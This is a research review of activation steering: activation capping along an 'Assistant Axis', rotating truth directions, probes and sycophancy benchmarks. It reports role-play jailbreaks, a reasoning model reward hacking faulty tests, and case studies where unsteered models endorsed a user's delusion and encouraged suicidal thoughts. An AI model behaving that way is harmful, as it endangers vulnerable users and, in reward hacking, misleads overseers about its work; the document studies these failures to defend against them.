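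When the simulated users had no assigned personality, the topic category explained 53 to 64% of the variation in the model's traits. Creative writing and politics were at opposite ends of a scale from agreeable to antagonistic. This supports the view that models respond strongly to content. However, the effect sizes come from simulated users who were designed to contrast with each other, and real people may differ less clearly.

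### Putting a floor under the projection

To keep models close to the assistant, Lu and colleagues used a form of conditional steering called activation capping, which raises any projection below a fixed floor to that floor:

h → h − v × min(projection − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis scaled to a length of 1, and τ is the floor. If the floor is 3 and the projection is 1, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the projection to 3. If the projection is 5, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. The characters in the toy example would change as follows:

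| Character | Activation | Projection | Activation after capping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default assistant | (6, 2) | 6 | (6, 2) |
| Analyst | (5, 1) | 5 | (5, 1) |
| Pirate | (1, 4) | 1 | (3, 4) |
| Ghost | (0, 1) | 0 | (3, 1) |

Capping moves the pirate towards the assistant but leaves its second number at 4, so some of what makes it a pirate remains.

Capping had to act on several neighbouring layers at once to have a useful effect. The researchers tried different groups of layers and four floors to find the best balance between preventing harm and preserving ability. They chose layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. For both models, they set the floor at the 25th percentile of the projections from the role-play experiment, which included default replies.

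This floor is close to the average projection of a default reply, so many tokens in ordinary replies probably fall below it. Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, nonetheless describes capping as a light intervention that acts only when activations leave their normal range.

The main test used 1,100 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Each contained an instruction to play a character likely to comply with a harmful request, followed by the request itself. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary gives the reduction as roughly 50%.

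With a 60% reduction from capping, a model that gave harmful replies to 80 of 100 jailbreaks would still give about 32. Without a jailbreak, the models gave harmful replies to at most 4.5% of the same questions. The researchers chose the layers and floor using these same tests, so the reduction might be smaller on new prompts.

More importantly for long conversations, each jailbreak test consisted of a system prompt, one question and one reply. The 60% figure therefore measures resistance to an instruction to play a harmful character, not how well capping prevents the gradual drift seen in therapy-like and philosophical conversations.

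### The replayed conversations

The evidence on longer conversations comes from a handful of case studies in which a person or another model played the user. Lu and colleagues first ran each conversation without steering, then replayed it with the same user messages and capping on.

In one conversation, a user became convinced they were discovering consciousness in Qwen. Qwen was cautious at first but came to support the belief, and it reassured the user that they were not losing touch with reality, even after the user mentioned their family was worried. With capping, it discussed AI consciousness more cautiously and encouraged healthier behaviour.

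In another conversation, a user told Qwen about a traumatic experience and gradually withdrew from other people. The unsteered model presented itself as a constant companion, supported the withdrawal and missed a possible reference to suicide. The capped model offered emotional support and also suggested contact with others.

In the third, a user became attached to Llama, which claimed that their relationship was special. When the user later expressed suicidal thoughts, the unsteered model encouraged them. The capped model recognised serious distress and suggested that the user connect with other people. The researchers don't claim that its replies were the best way to help.

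Capping also worked in the insider-trading conversation. Qwen was still willing to play the broker, but it refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. This behavior resembles that of the capped pirate in the toy example, which moves closer to the assistant but keeps some of its character.

These cases show that capping can change harmful replies deep into a conversation, but they can't show how often it does, because the researchers picked conversations in which the unsteered model had behaved badly. Some might also have gone better by chance on a second attempt without capping. Replaying each one many times with and without capping would show how much of the improvement came from capping. The researchers also used these cases to confirm their choice of settings, so they aren't an independent test of those settings.

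Another limitation of replaying fixed messages is that the user can't react to what the capped model says. For example, the unsteered model might promise to be a user's only friend, and the user might reply that they won't need anyone else. If the capped model instead suggests calling their sister, the replay still follows with the same reply. A real user might call her, get angry, or explain why they can't.

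This could make the test too hard or too easy. The capped model has to respond to messages that its own replies might never have prompted, so capping might work better in a live conversation. But the scripted user also never argues with the capped model's advice or tries a new way around its refusals. The researchers found that reusing the old messages didn't seriously disrupt the flow of the conversation, but that doesn't show how a user would have responded to the capped model.

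Keeping the user's messages fixed helps separate the effect of capping from the effect of what the user says, since the latest message strongly predicts a model's position on the axis. But it also removes one of the main ways capping could help, because calmer replies can't keep the user's messages from escalating if those messages are already written. A live test would need new conversations with and without capping, and judges who read each one as a whole. It should also measure repetition, since a capped model might make the same suggestion in every reply.

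### When the projection recovers but the behaviour does not

Capping assumes that restoring a model's position on the axis will restore its behaviour. Ding and colleagues tested a related idea on Qwen 3 32B after a coding session. They measured how far the session had lowered the model's projection onto the axis, then added the axis vector at layer 32 at four strengths, from zero to 1.5 times that distance. The projection returned to the assistant's range, but the answers didn't sound more like the default assistant, and their score fell by 0.24 points on the scale from 0 to 3.

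This isn't a direct test of capping, which acts on eight later layers and only on low projections. The behaviour was also much milder than encouraging a delusion, and the researchers didn't check whether steering had damaged the text. Still, a developer who watches only the projection could think a model has recovered when its behaviour hasn't. In a trust test in *Social Priors* (2026), steering Qwen along the axis also had little effect, changing the amount of money it sent by at most $0.42.

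Ding and colleagues had more success inserting a reminder of about 78 tokens into the conversation, which brought nearly every model close to the top score. But the reminder told the model that it had no aesthetic preferences, which is almost the answer the judge scored highest. The higher scores are probably better evidence that models follow recent instructions than that their character has recovered. Even so, developers could easily try a similar reminder in the therapy-like conversations before turning to capping.

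The floor also depends on the language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis for Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages. Cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish. The average default reply was above the English floor in English but below it in the other 30 languages, and it tended to be lowest in languages with little text on the web. Capping with the English floor would therefore alter the model's normal behaviour in all 30. If a user switched from English to Swahili halfway through a conversation, capping could suddenly become much stronger.

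Ordinary steering along the axis transferred better. Yoo and colleagues used a jailbreak that tells the model to play an unscrupulous character, translated into nine languages. The model gave clear, useful help with 51% of the harmful requests without steering, and with 23% when steered towards the assistant. Strong steering along the English axis worked about as well as steering along each language's own axis. These results replicate the link between the axis and role-play jailbreaks, but they also come from single replies rather than whole conversations.

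### Reasoning models and human users

None of the models in the Assistant Axis study used any reasoning training, and the researchers switched off Qwen's thinking mode. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) applied capping to a reasoning model, Qwen3.5-27B, to reduce reward hacking, in which a model games a test instead of doing the task properly. The model worked on programming problems with faulty tests that it could pass only by cheating. The runs used to study this behaviour lasted up to 120 turns and contained about 80,000 tokens each.

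They built a direction from reasoning in which the model planned to cheat and reasoning in which it declined to. During each run, they capped the projection on that direction, because here a high projection was associated with planning to cheat. They edited only the reasoning tokens, at a single layer. This significantly reduced cheating without a comparable loss of coherence or ability. Written instructions against cheating also worked well.

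Meek and colleagues noticed that the projection was especially unstable shortly before the model cheated. Capping suits brief spikes like these because it acts on each token separately, while an average over the whole reply could hide them. The experiment shows that capping can work during long reasoning tasks. But a direction for cheating on tests is narrower than one for the assistant's whole character, and the experiment didn't include a distressed or persistent user.

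The evidence from human users concerns monitoring activations rather than capping them. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), 246 people chatted with Llama-3.1-8B. Some saw scores for six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy. The software calculated these scores from the model's activations after each user message, before the model began its reply.

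People who saw a display based on the model's activations judged and predicted its behaviour somewhat better than those who didn't, with an effect size of 0.36. A display that changed with each turn worked better than one that stayed the same. Activations can therefore give people useful warning of a change in behaviour, but it would take a similar experiment to show that capping them improves the conversation itself.

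### Giving a base model an assistant role

Steering might also create the assistant character in a base model, which has had no post-training. Lu and colleagues took the Assistant Axis from post-trained models and used it to steer the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. Steering made the base models more likely to complete sentences such as "My job is to" with descriptions of supportive professions, including therapists and consultants. Post-training therefore seems to build the assistant partly from human characters already represented in the base model.

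The forum post *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* reports training steering vectors for every layer of Qwen3-4B-Base to make it better at predicting example conversations, without changing the model's weights. Each version had either one or three vectors per layer, for a total of 92,000 to 276,000 trained numbers. In the better versions, the model answered questions, called itself an AI assistant and usually stopped at the end of its turn.

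This lasted for about six to eight exchanges, after which the model began to write the user's messages as well as its own. Repetitive requests, such as a series of sums, caused problems sooner. At about three times the normal steering strength, the model tended to answer in Spanish, and above about four times it stopped immediately.

The evaluation used only 25 tasks and one LLM judge, and the author's impressions didn't always match the scores. A developer could hide the main fault by ending the reply whenever the model began writing the user's turn. The author chose not to because one aim was to see whether the model could take turns properly by itself.

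The short training examples may explain why the behaviour didn't last. The author had only enough memory to train on 256 tokens at a time, far fewer than six to eight exchanges usually contain. In the DIAL experiment, training with earlier turns in the context greatly reduced fading. Longer examples might help these vectors in the same way.

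## Whether a direction keeps its meaning as the conversation grows

Experimenters usually build a steering vector from short examples and then apply it throughout a conversation. This assumes that a direction in activation space represents the same concept at turn 1 and turn 30. If the model's direction for a concept rotates as the context grows, a fixed vector will lose some of its effect, and after a large enough rotation it will have the opposite effect.

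Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the direction for "true" is (1, 0) at the start of a conversation. Adding a steering vector of (1, 0) raises the "true" score, which is the activation's projection onto the model's current "true" direction, by 1. If that direction later rotates by 60 degrees, to (0.5, 0.87), adding the same steering vector raises the score by only 0.5. The change in score equals the cosine of the angle between the steering vector and the current direction, so it is zero at 90 degrees and negative beyond that.

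| Rotation | Change in score at strength 1 | Strength needed to raise the score by 1 | Sideways push at that strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 1.15 | 0.58 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 2 | 1.73 |
| 90° | 0 | none works | – |
| 120° | −0.5 | −2 | 1.73 |

If the direction rotated by 60 degrees, a developer could compensate by doubling the strength, but most of the doubled push would be perpendicular to the rotated direction and would affect whatever else the activations encode. Beyond 90 degrees, a stronger push does more harm unless the developer knows to reverse it.

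### Fitting a direction for factuality

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested how stable such directions are, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. The researchers used yes/no questions with known answers, with Yes and No correct equally often. Generic questions covered the model's identity and basic science, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Others concerned the topic of a particular conversation, such as whether the model experiences qualia (subjective conscious experiences).

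For each question, the researchers wrote "Yes" or "No" as the model's reply and recorded the residual stream as the model processed that word. This let them examine both the right and the wrong answer, whichever one the model would have chosen. They fitted a logistic regression to 90% of the generic questions, which gave a direction and a factuality score for any answer. They subtracted the incorrect answer's score from the correct answer's and added up the differences over all the questions. The total, called the margin, is negative when the wrong answers score higher overall than the right ones.

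The researchers' first direction failed an easy test. They told Gemma that it was opposite day and showed it two questions with wrong answers. Within three turns, wrong answers to new questions scored as more factual than right ones. The direction may have tracked the answer an assistant is expected to give, which is normally the true one. So they added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data, to find a direction that identified the true answer with or without the instruction.

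### Which answers changed sides

They then replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had written them, although it had not. One, from earlier research, was about the model's own consciousness. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in the body, according to some Indian traditions) and eventually called itself a god.

Even with the improved direction, the margin for questions about each conversation's topic turned negative, while the margin for generic questions stayed about the same. Gemma's own answers changed similarly. The table shows the percentage of questions Gemma answered correctly.

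| Questions | No conversation | After opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Model identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

Guessing would get about half the questions right, so a score of 0% means that Gemma's answers had reversed. The answers about chakras had moved to the other side of the factuality direction, but the direction as a whole had not rotated, because it still worked for general facts such as those about sound in a vacuum.

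This would make the problem hard to notice, because a developer who used general-knowledge questions to check a steering vector halfway through a conversation would find that it still worked. Conditional steering could even leave the errors in place. For example, the threshold might be 0, and a true claim about chakras might normally have a projection of 2 and a false one −2. If the conversation swaps these projections, conditional steering will leave the false claim alone and edit the true one.

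The researchers chose the layer partly by how well it classified generic questions after these conversations, which favours stable results for those questions. But the pattern was similar at every layer where they could read factuality reliably, from about a third of the way through the model onward. The pattern was somewhat weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3, and the 4B version showed little change. They also reproduced the opposite-day reversal in Qwen3 14B, but couldn't use that model for the consciousness conversation because it got only 52.2% of those questions right to begin with.

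### Replays, arguments and stories

Lampinen and colleagues held the consciousness conversation again with Gemma itself, to check whether replaying someone else's words had caused the change. They changed the user's messages only where Gemma's replies required it. The margin reversed in much the same way, so a model doesn't have to write the claims itself for the reversal to happen. It is enough that they appear in the context as its past replies.

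In another script, two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing.

Stories had much less effect than the conversations did. Factuality scores barely moved when the user asked for a story and the model wrote about a civilisation inside the sun. They moved somewhat more when the story was about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious. So false statements in the context aren't enough to cause a reversal, and it seems to matter that the model appears to have made them in its own voice. The questions came after the story had ended, so this test doesn't show how Gemma represents a character's claims within the story.

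The researchers also added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation. The user said the model had been under evaluation and asked it to report any problems with its replies, and the model criticised those replies. This moved the chakra margin substantially back towards the correct answers, but it stayed negative. The margin for generic questions unexpectedly shrank, although Gemma still got 94.8% of them right.

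### Steering before and after a conversation

The researchers measured those scores just after the answer, when steering can no longer change it. To test steering, they fitted a separate direction at the token just before the answer, to predict whether the answer would be Yes or No. They again used generic questions, with and without the opposite-day prompt.

With no conversation in the context, pushing along this direction made Gemma more likely to answer Yes to questions about both chakras and consciousness. After the chakras conversation, the same push made Gemma more likely to answer No to the chakra questions. After the consciousness conversation, it still made Yes more likely.

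This is direct evidence that a fixed vector can have the opposite of its intended effect later in a conversation, but it comes from one of only two conversations. The vector steered the model toward answering Yes, and half of the correct answers were No, so the test doesn't show that an honesty vector would make a model lie. In the consciousness conversation, the factuality margin reversed but the effect of steering did not, so a reversed margin doesn't reliably predict that steering will reverse. The honesty vector from Herbster and colleagues worked against hostile prompts and on a model with harmful training, so not every vector fails in a difficult context.

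Partial losses may be more common than reversals. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors made from prompts that brought out a style. The traits became significantly weaker when the vectors were used for summaries and emails. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists possible reasons for such failures, including changes in the geometry of activations between contexts, badly chosen strengths, and vectors that mix several features.

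### How far a passage rotates a truth vector

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured rotation directly, using single passages instead of conversations. They tested four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on fact checks, film synopses, legal texts and general-knowledge claims. For each claim, they told the model to support it and then to refute it, once with a relevant passage and once without. They recorded the activations just before the model began to write, then subtracted the activation for the false response from the activation for the true one. This gave each claim one truth vector with the passage and one without, and they measured the angle between the two and compared their lengths.

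In early layers, the two vectors were nearly perpendicular. The angle between them then fell sharply but never reached zero. It was smallest around layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, and between layers 20 and 25 in the two smaller models. In later layers it stayed level for most kinds of text, but in three of the models it rose again for political fact checks and for passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training.

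The researchers compared relevant passages with five kinds of irrelevant text, from random characters to passages about other claims. The table shows how many more degrees the relevant passages rotated the vector in the final layer. A negative number means the irrelevant text rotated it more.

| Model | Passage contradicts what the model learned | Passage agrees with it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 to 22.4 | −10.3 to 2.5 |
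| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 12.5 to 16.7 | 0.1 to 4.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.8 to 8.5 | −9.1 to −1.5 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 2.0 to 4.9 | −3.1 to 1.7 |

These are differences between angles, so how much they would weaken a steering vector's effect depends on how far the direction has already rotated. An extra 22 degrees would reduce the effect from 1 to 0.93 if the direction had not yet rotated, but from 0.64 to 0.31 if it had already rotated by 50 degrees.

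Context also changed the length of the truth vector. In the final layer, the ratio of its length with the passage to its length without it ranged from 0.85 to 1.34. The paper's text describes this as a ratio of distances, but the printed formula squares the lengths. If the formula is correct, the vector became at most about 16% longer. A longer vector means true and false responses are further apart, so a push of fixed size covers less of the gap. This is a minor problem for steering compared with the rotations.

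This may not be a rotation of truth, however. For each claim, the vector is the difference between the model's activations when it is told to support the claim and when it is told to refute it. The truth label only decides which is subtracted from which. Swapping the label reverses both vectors, so the angle between them would be the same even if every label were wrong. The rotation shows that context changes how the model represents taking a side on a claim, which may or may not involve whether the claim is true.

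Adarsh and colleagues also steered along averaged truth vectors, for which the labels do matter. With a passage in the context, steering could reverse the response to every test claim in Llama, Mistral and SmolLM. In Qwen, a contradicting passage reduced the share of reversed responses from 57% to 11%. But the researchers reported results at the best layer and strength for each condition, so these figures don't measure how well one fixed setting would work both before and after the passage appeared. The best layers were mostly in the middle of the models, where context rotates the vectors least.

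Choosing a middle layer may therefore avoid some of the problem. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern for directions that make a model more likely to write about a concept. The best direction depended on the context. In early layers, a direction taken from one context and used in another had less than a tenth of the alignment of the second context's own direction.

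### A changed view of the truth, or a role

The reversals in Gemma could mean that the conversation changed what the model represents as true. They could also mean that the model is representing what is true for the character it is playing, while keeping its ordinary knowledge elsewhere. A developer could still find a direction for ordinary truth only in the second case.

Lampinen and colleagues favour the role-play reading, and their controls mostly support it. The margin swings with each speaker in an argument, and one critical exchange undoes much of the shift. A lasting change of view would not explain either result. The incomplete recovery is weaker evidence for a lasting change, because the earlier replies were still in the context and could have kept part of the role active.

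*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) also shows that probes, which are classifiers that read a property from activations, can still detect ordinary truth while a model plays a character, at least after a short prompt and one question. Three models, including Gemma 3 27B, answered factual questions as themselves and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, giving 8,916 responses in total. Many of the eight earlier probes tested failed to mark the characters' claims as false, especially when the true and false answers both followed the same character prompt. The best results came from a new probe trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflicted with an instruction, so that obedience couldn't serve as a sign of truth.

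Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found much less change. They used prompts, examples or fine-tuning to make Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B play historical characters such as Darwin. The models fluently asserted outdated science, but their truth scores for those claims hardly changed. Fine-tuning Llama on a character moved the scores only 5% of the way from false to true, and the model defended 14% of the claims when challenged.

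This seems to conflict with the reversals in Gemma. The conflict may arise because the prompts used by Sturgeon and colleagues mainly described a person, while in the replayed conversations the model made claims about the topic of the test questions. The source of the statements is a less likely explanation. Sturgeon and colleagues read statements from the user's message and Lampinen and colleagues read the model's own answer, but the results changed little when Sturgeon and colleagues moved the statements into the model's turn. The models and probes also differed, so settling this would require testing both kinds of context on one model.

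Some training produced a larger change. Training on harmful advice rotated Llama's truth direction by about 55 degrees (a cosine of 0.58), and a deeper form of character training rotated it by about 66 degrees on average. In the two-number example, a vector made beforehand would keep 58% of its effect after the first kind of training and 40% after the second. Developers should therefore rebuild steering vectors after fine-tuning a model, even if conversations alone cause no lasting change.

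The role-play reading fits the evidence better, but a fixed vector is still unreliable under it. If the direction represents what is true for the current character, steering towards "true" while the model plays a character who believes it is a god could make the model claim to be a god more confidently.

### Refitting the direction and following it by turn

One remedy is to fit the direction on a wider range of contexts. The opposite-day examples were an attempt at this, but they didn't prevent the reversals in longer conversations. Which examples are used seems to matter more than how many. If truth and the expected answer agree in every example, a direction fitted to those examples could represent either one.

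*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. In a simple game, the prompt gave Gemma-2-9B a secret value of 0 or 1, and training rewarded it for telling the truth to an ally and lying to a rival. A probe fitted only on conversations with the ally almost perfectly reversed the truth in conversations with the rival, where its AUROC (the chance of ranking a random true case above a random false one) was 0.006. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. This second probe had about twice as many examples, but its score shows that the secret value could still be read from the model's activations.

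A better probe may not be a better steering vector, though. Adding the direction from the mixed examples made this model tell the rival the truth in at most 2 of 1,000 cases. In a version that lied because of an instruction, the mixed direction also influenced the answers less than the direction from ally conversations alone, at the layer where Jayabahu compared them. Training on longer contexts did help DIAL's adapter sustain a concept over ten turns, but that test didn't involve truth.

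Another remedy is to refit the direction at every turn. This needs labelled examples about the current topic each time, since general facts can stay on the same side of the direction while the topic's answers switch sides. Refitting can also make the direction appear to rotate. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 versions of a system prompt and refitted the probe for each, using only conversations with the ally. On conversations with the rival, the refitted probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000, which looks like a series of reversals. A single probe fitted on another prompt scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same cases. But a fixed probe did worse when the model had to work out the secret value instead of reading it in the prompt. It scored 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000.

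None of these studies refitted a steering vector at each turn and then used it to steer a long conversation. It would take less work to copy the conversation at intervals, as Ding and colleagues did, and test the copy with questions about the current topic, with steering on and off. If steering made the answers less accurate, the developer could switch it off or refit the vector before continuing. Because this check measures the effect of steering directly, it would work whether what the model represents as true had changed or only the role it was playing.

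## Sycophancy under repeated pushback and in groups of models

A model can give a correct answer and then abandon it because the user objects. This is a form of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user instead of saying what the model otherwise would. Sycophancy can do serious harm over a long conversation, as when Qwen came to support a user's delusion in the Assistant Axis case study. Steering seems like a natural remedy because its strength stays the same from the first objection to the fifth, but most sycophancy experiments include at most one objection.

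### Turn of flip and number of flips

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun et al., 2025) introduced SYCON-Bench, a set of 500 scripted conversations with five user messages each. In 100 conversations, the model is given a position to defend in a debate, and the user repeats the same sentence of disagreement four times. The other 400 begin with a question that assumes a stereotype or a false claim is true. The user then defends that assumption, for example by citing personal experience or expressing open disbelief. GPT-4o labels whether each reply keeps to the position the model should hold.

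The benchmark has two measures, turn of flip and number of flips. Hong and colleagues define turn of flip as the first turn in which the model takes a wrong position, but some of their averages are below 1, so they seem to count the replies before that turn. A model that never gives way scores 5. Number of flips is how many times the label changes from one reply to the next, so it can be at most 4.

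Suppose a user asks why people use only a tenth of their brains. The model explains that this is a myth, and explains it again when the user mentions a teacher who taught it. The user insists, and the model says there may be something in the figure after all. It returns to the correction in its fourth reply, then gives way again in its fifth after another complaint. With 1 for holding the position and 0 for giving way, we can compare this conversation with two simpler ones:

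| Replies 1 to 5 | Turn of flip | Number of flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 1 0 1 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 1 1 1 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model in the bottom row accepts the myth immediately and sticks to it, yet it has the same number of flips as the model that corrects the user five times. The number of flips is therefore hard to interpret without the turn of flip.

In the debates, Qwen2.5-7B kept its position for 0.83 replies on average and changed it 2.63 times, while Qwen2.5-72B kept its position for 4.90 replies and changed it 0.02 times. False claims were harder to resist, and the best of the 17 models, DeepSeek-R1, lasted 3.21 replies. Ignorance explains only some of these failures, because when models were asked directly whether the claims they had failed to correct were true, they answered correctly 51 to 75% of the time, depending on the model.

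A model should yield to a good argument, so fewer flips aren't always better. *FIGS* (2026), a rival benchmark, criticises SYCON-Bench because its users never offer a valid reason to change position, so every change counts as a failure. A model could get a perfect score by ignoring everything the user said after the first message. To rule this out, a test needs some conversations in which the user is right, as in the clinical study by Guo and colleagues.

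Five scripted messages also put only mild pressure on a model. *SPINE* (2026) uses conversations of up to 25 turns, in which a simulated user bases each challenge on the model's last reply and can therefore target a weak point. None of the steering experiments below used a test like this.

### Separate vectors for false agreement, true agreement and praise

A vector that made a model disagree with everything would improve its score on SYCON-Bench but make it worse to talk to. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) looked for a more selective approach, making separate mean-difference vectors for sycophantic agreement (repeating a user's false claim), genuine agreement (repeating a true claim) and sycophantic praise (such as calling a professor brilliant for asking what 18 − 12 is).

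If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model agrees, this is sycophantic only if the model would otherwise have answered correctly. The researchers therefore kept only questions that the model answered correctly in at least 40 of 50 attempts when the user expressed no view, and on which it clearly preferred the right answer to any other.

In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 they were nearly perpendicular, with a similarity of about 0.07. The praise direction was nearly perpendicular to both throughout. Adding the sycophantic agreement vector changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over layers, and changed the rates of the other two behaviours by at most about 1 point.

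The separation may not be specific to sycophancy. The two kinds of agreement differ only in whether the claim is true, so the vector for false agreement may combine a general direction for agreement with a direction for falsehood. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how this relates to honesty. In practice, a developer mainly needs to know whether subtracting the vector reduces false agreement without reducing true agreement.

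On 2,451 harder questions about popular misconceptions, the vector had a weak effect. Agreement with false claims fell from 49.8% to 45.3%, and agreement with true claims fell from 6.2% to 6.0%. The effect was selective, but the model agreed with true claims so rarely to begin with that this rate had little room to fall.

### A quarter of a turn

Vennemeyer and colleagues also ran a multi-turn test on Qwen3-30B, using the SYCON-Bench conversations about false claims. They made new vectors from labelled replies to that benchmark and steered towards sycophancy to see whether the model would give way sooner.

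| Vector added | Change in turn of flip | Change in number of flips |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | −0.260 | +0.140 |
| Genuine agreement | −0.020 | +0.100 |

Neither vector changed how often the model praised the user. The researchers stress that the sycophantic-agreement vector had 13 times the effect of the genuine-agreement vector on the turn of flip. This ratio is large mainly because the genuine-agreement vector moved the score by only 0.020. If it had moved the score by 0.040, which would still be negligible, the ratio would have been 6.5. The researchers avoided this problem in their single-reply tests by counting any side effect below one percentage point as a full point. For the number of flips, the ratio was only 1.4. Hong and colleagues had declined to report that measure for these conversations because a model with no stated position to defend can shift in ways that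 are hard to interpret.

A change of 0.26 is about 5% of the 0-to-5 scale. It would result if the model gave way one reply sooner in a quarter of the conversations, or if in one in twenty it gave way immediately instead of holding to the end. But the differences between models on these conversations are also fairly small. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B are only 0.42 apart, so the steering effect is more than half the gap between two models that differ about tenfold in size.

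It could also be partly noise. When Hong and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B four different system prompts, its turn of flip on false claims ranged from 1.74 to 2.00, also a gap of 0.26. The differences between prompts were not statistically significant. Vennemeyer and colleagues give no error bars for their multi-turn result. Comparing each conversation with and without steering could detect a smaller effect than comparing averages, but they don't report such an analysis.

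A developer would also want to steer in the opposite direction, which the researchers didn't test over several turns. The effect may not be equally large in both directions. On the misconception questions, subtracting the vector lowered false agreement by 4.5 points, while adding it raised false agreement by 2.9.

### Two small models with no usable direction

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, doubted whether there was a direction to steer. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions, then replied with one of four scripted objections, in which the user expressed simple doubt, claimed to be an expert, was upset by the answer, or said that everyone else disagreed. An LLM judge checked which answer the model finally committed to.

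After objections, Qwen switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 41.8% of cases and Llama in 43.1%. When the first answer was wrong, the same objections led to the right one in only 12.5% and 14.0% of cases. Asking these models to check their work did more harm than good, although the rates aren't directly comparable because there are many wrong answers to switch to and only one right one.

The most effective objection depended on the model. Qwen switched its answer 49.7% of the time after simple doubt and 37.7% after an emotional appeal, while Llama switched 37.8% of the time after doubt and 52.4% after the emotional appeal. A steering test that uses only one kind of objection could therefore make one model look much firmer than another just because of the objection chosen. Llama also withdrew its answer without choosing a new one in 8.2% of cases, compared with 1.4% for Qwen. Counting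 only switches would leave out these withdrawals.

To look for a direction, Aamir and Bin Adil recorded the residual stream at the last token before the second answer. For each question on which a model sometimes switched its answer and sometimes kept it, they subtracted the average activation when it kept the answer from the average when it switched, then averaged these differences over questions. Comparing within questions keeps the vector from just reflecting which topics are difficult.

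In a pilot with 52 replies to 13 questions, the vector distinguished switches from holds with an AUROC of 0.81, but this score may be inflated because the same replies were used to compute the vector and to test it. Each reply's peculiarities pull the vector towards that reply. Because each Qwen activation has 1,536 numbers, far more than there were replies, this effect can make the method seem to separate even randomly labelled examples.

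The researchers used several checks to expose this problem. They tested the vector on whole questions they had left out when making it. They shuffled the labels within each question 20 times to see how well meaningless labels would score. They ran the same procedure on whether the user had objected at all, which the activations should certainly contain. They set a pass mark of 0.70 in advance.

| AUROC | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
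|---|---|---|
| On the examples used to make the vector | 0.623 | 0.708 |
| On new questions | 0.582 | 0.548 |
| Upper limit expected from shuffled labels | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| Whether the user objected, on new questions | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Both models fell far short of the pass mark. Qwen's score was barely above what shuffled labels could produce, and Llama's was below it. A fault in the procedure is unlikely to explain this, because the scores in the bottom row are perfect. The researchers had committed in advance to steer only after a pass, so the study did not test steering. It is evidence that these two models carry little or no linear signal of a coming switch at that position.

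### Steering attention heads instead of the residual stream

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) did steer two somewhat larger models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*. After the model answered a question, the user said "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They trained linear classifiers to recognise sycophantic switches from activations in the residual stream, the MLP layers (which process each token separately) and individual attention heads. They then steered away from sycophancy along the directions the classifiers had learned. The table shows the percentage of right answers that became wrong after the objection.

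| | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Random directions in attention heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| Residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |
| MLP layers | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Selected attention heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |

In Gemma, the residual-stream classifier was 99.6% accurate, but steering along its direction had no useful effect. In Llama, residual-stream steering did no better than steering along random directions in the attention heads. Steering the selected heads was the only method that clearly helped.

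The percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, about a fifth of the benchmark. If that was its size, head steering reduced Gemma's harmful switches from 35 out of 86 right answers to 31 out of 90, which could easily be chance. Llama's fell from 44 out of 85 to 21 out of 84, which is much more convincing.

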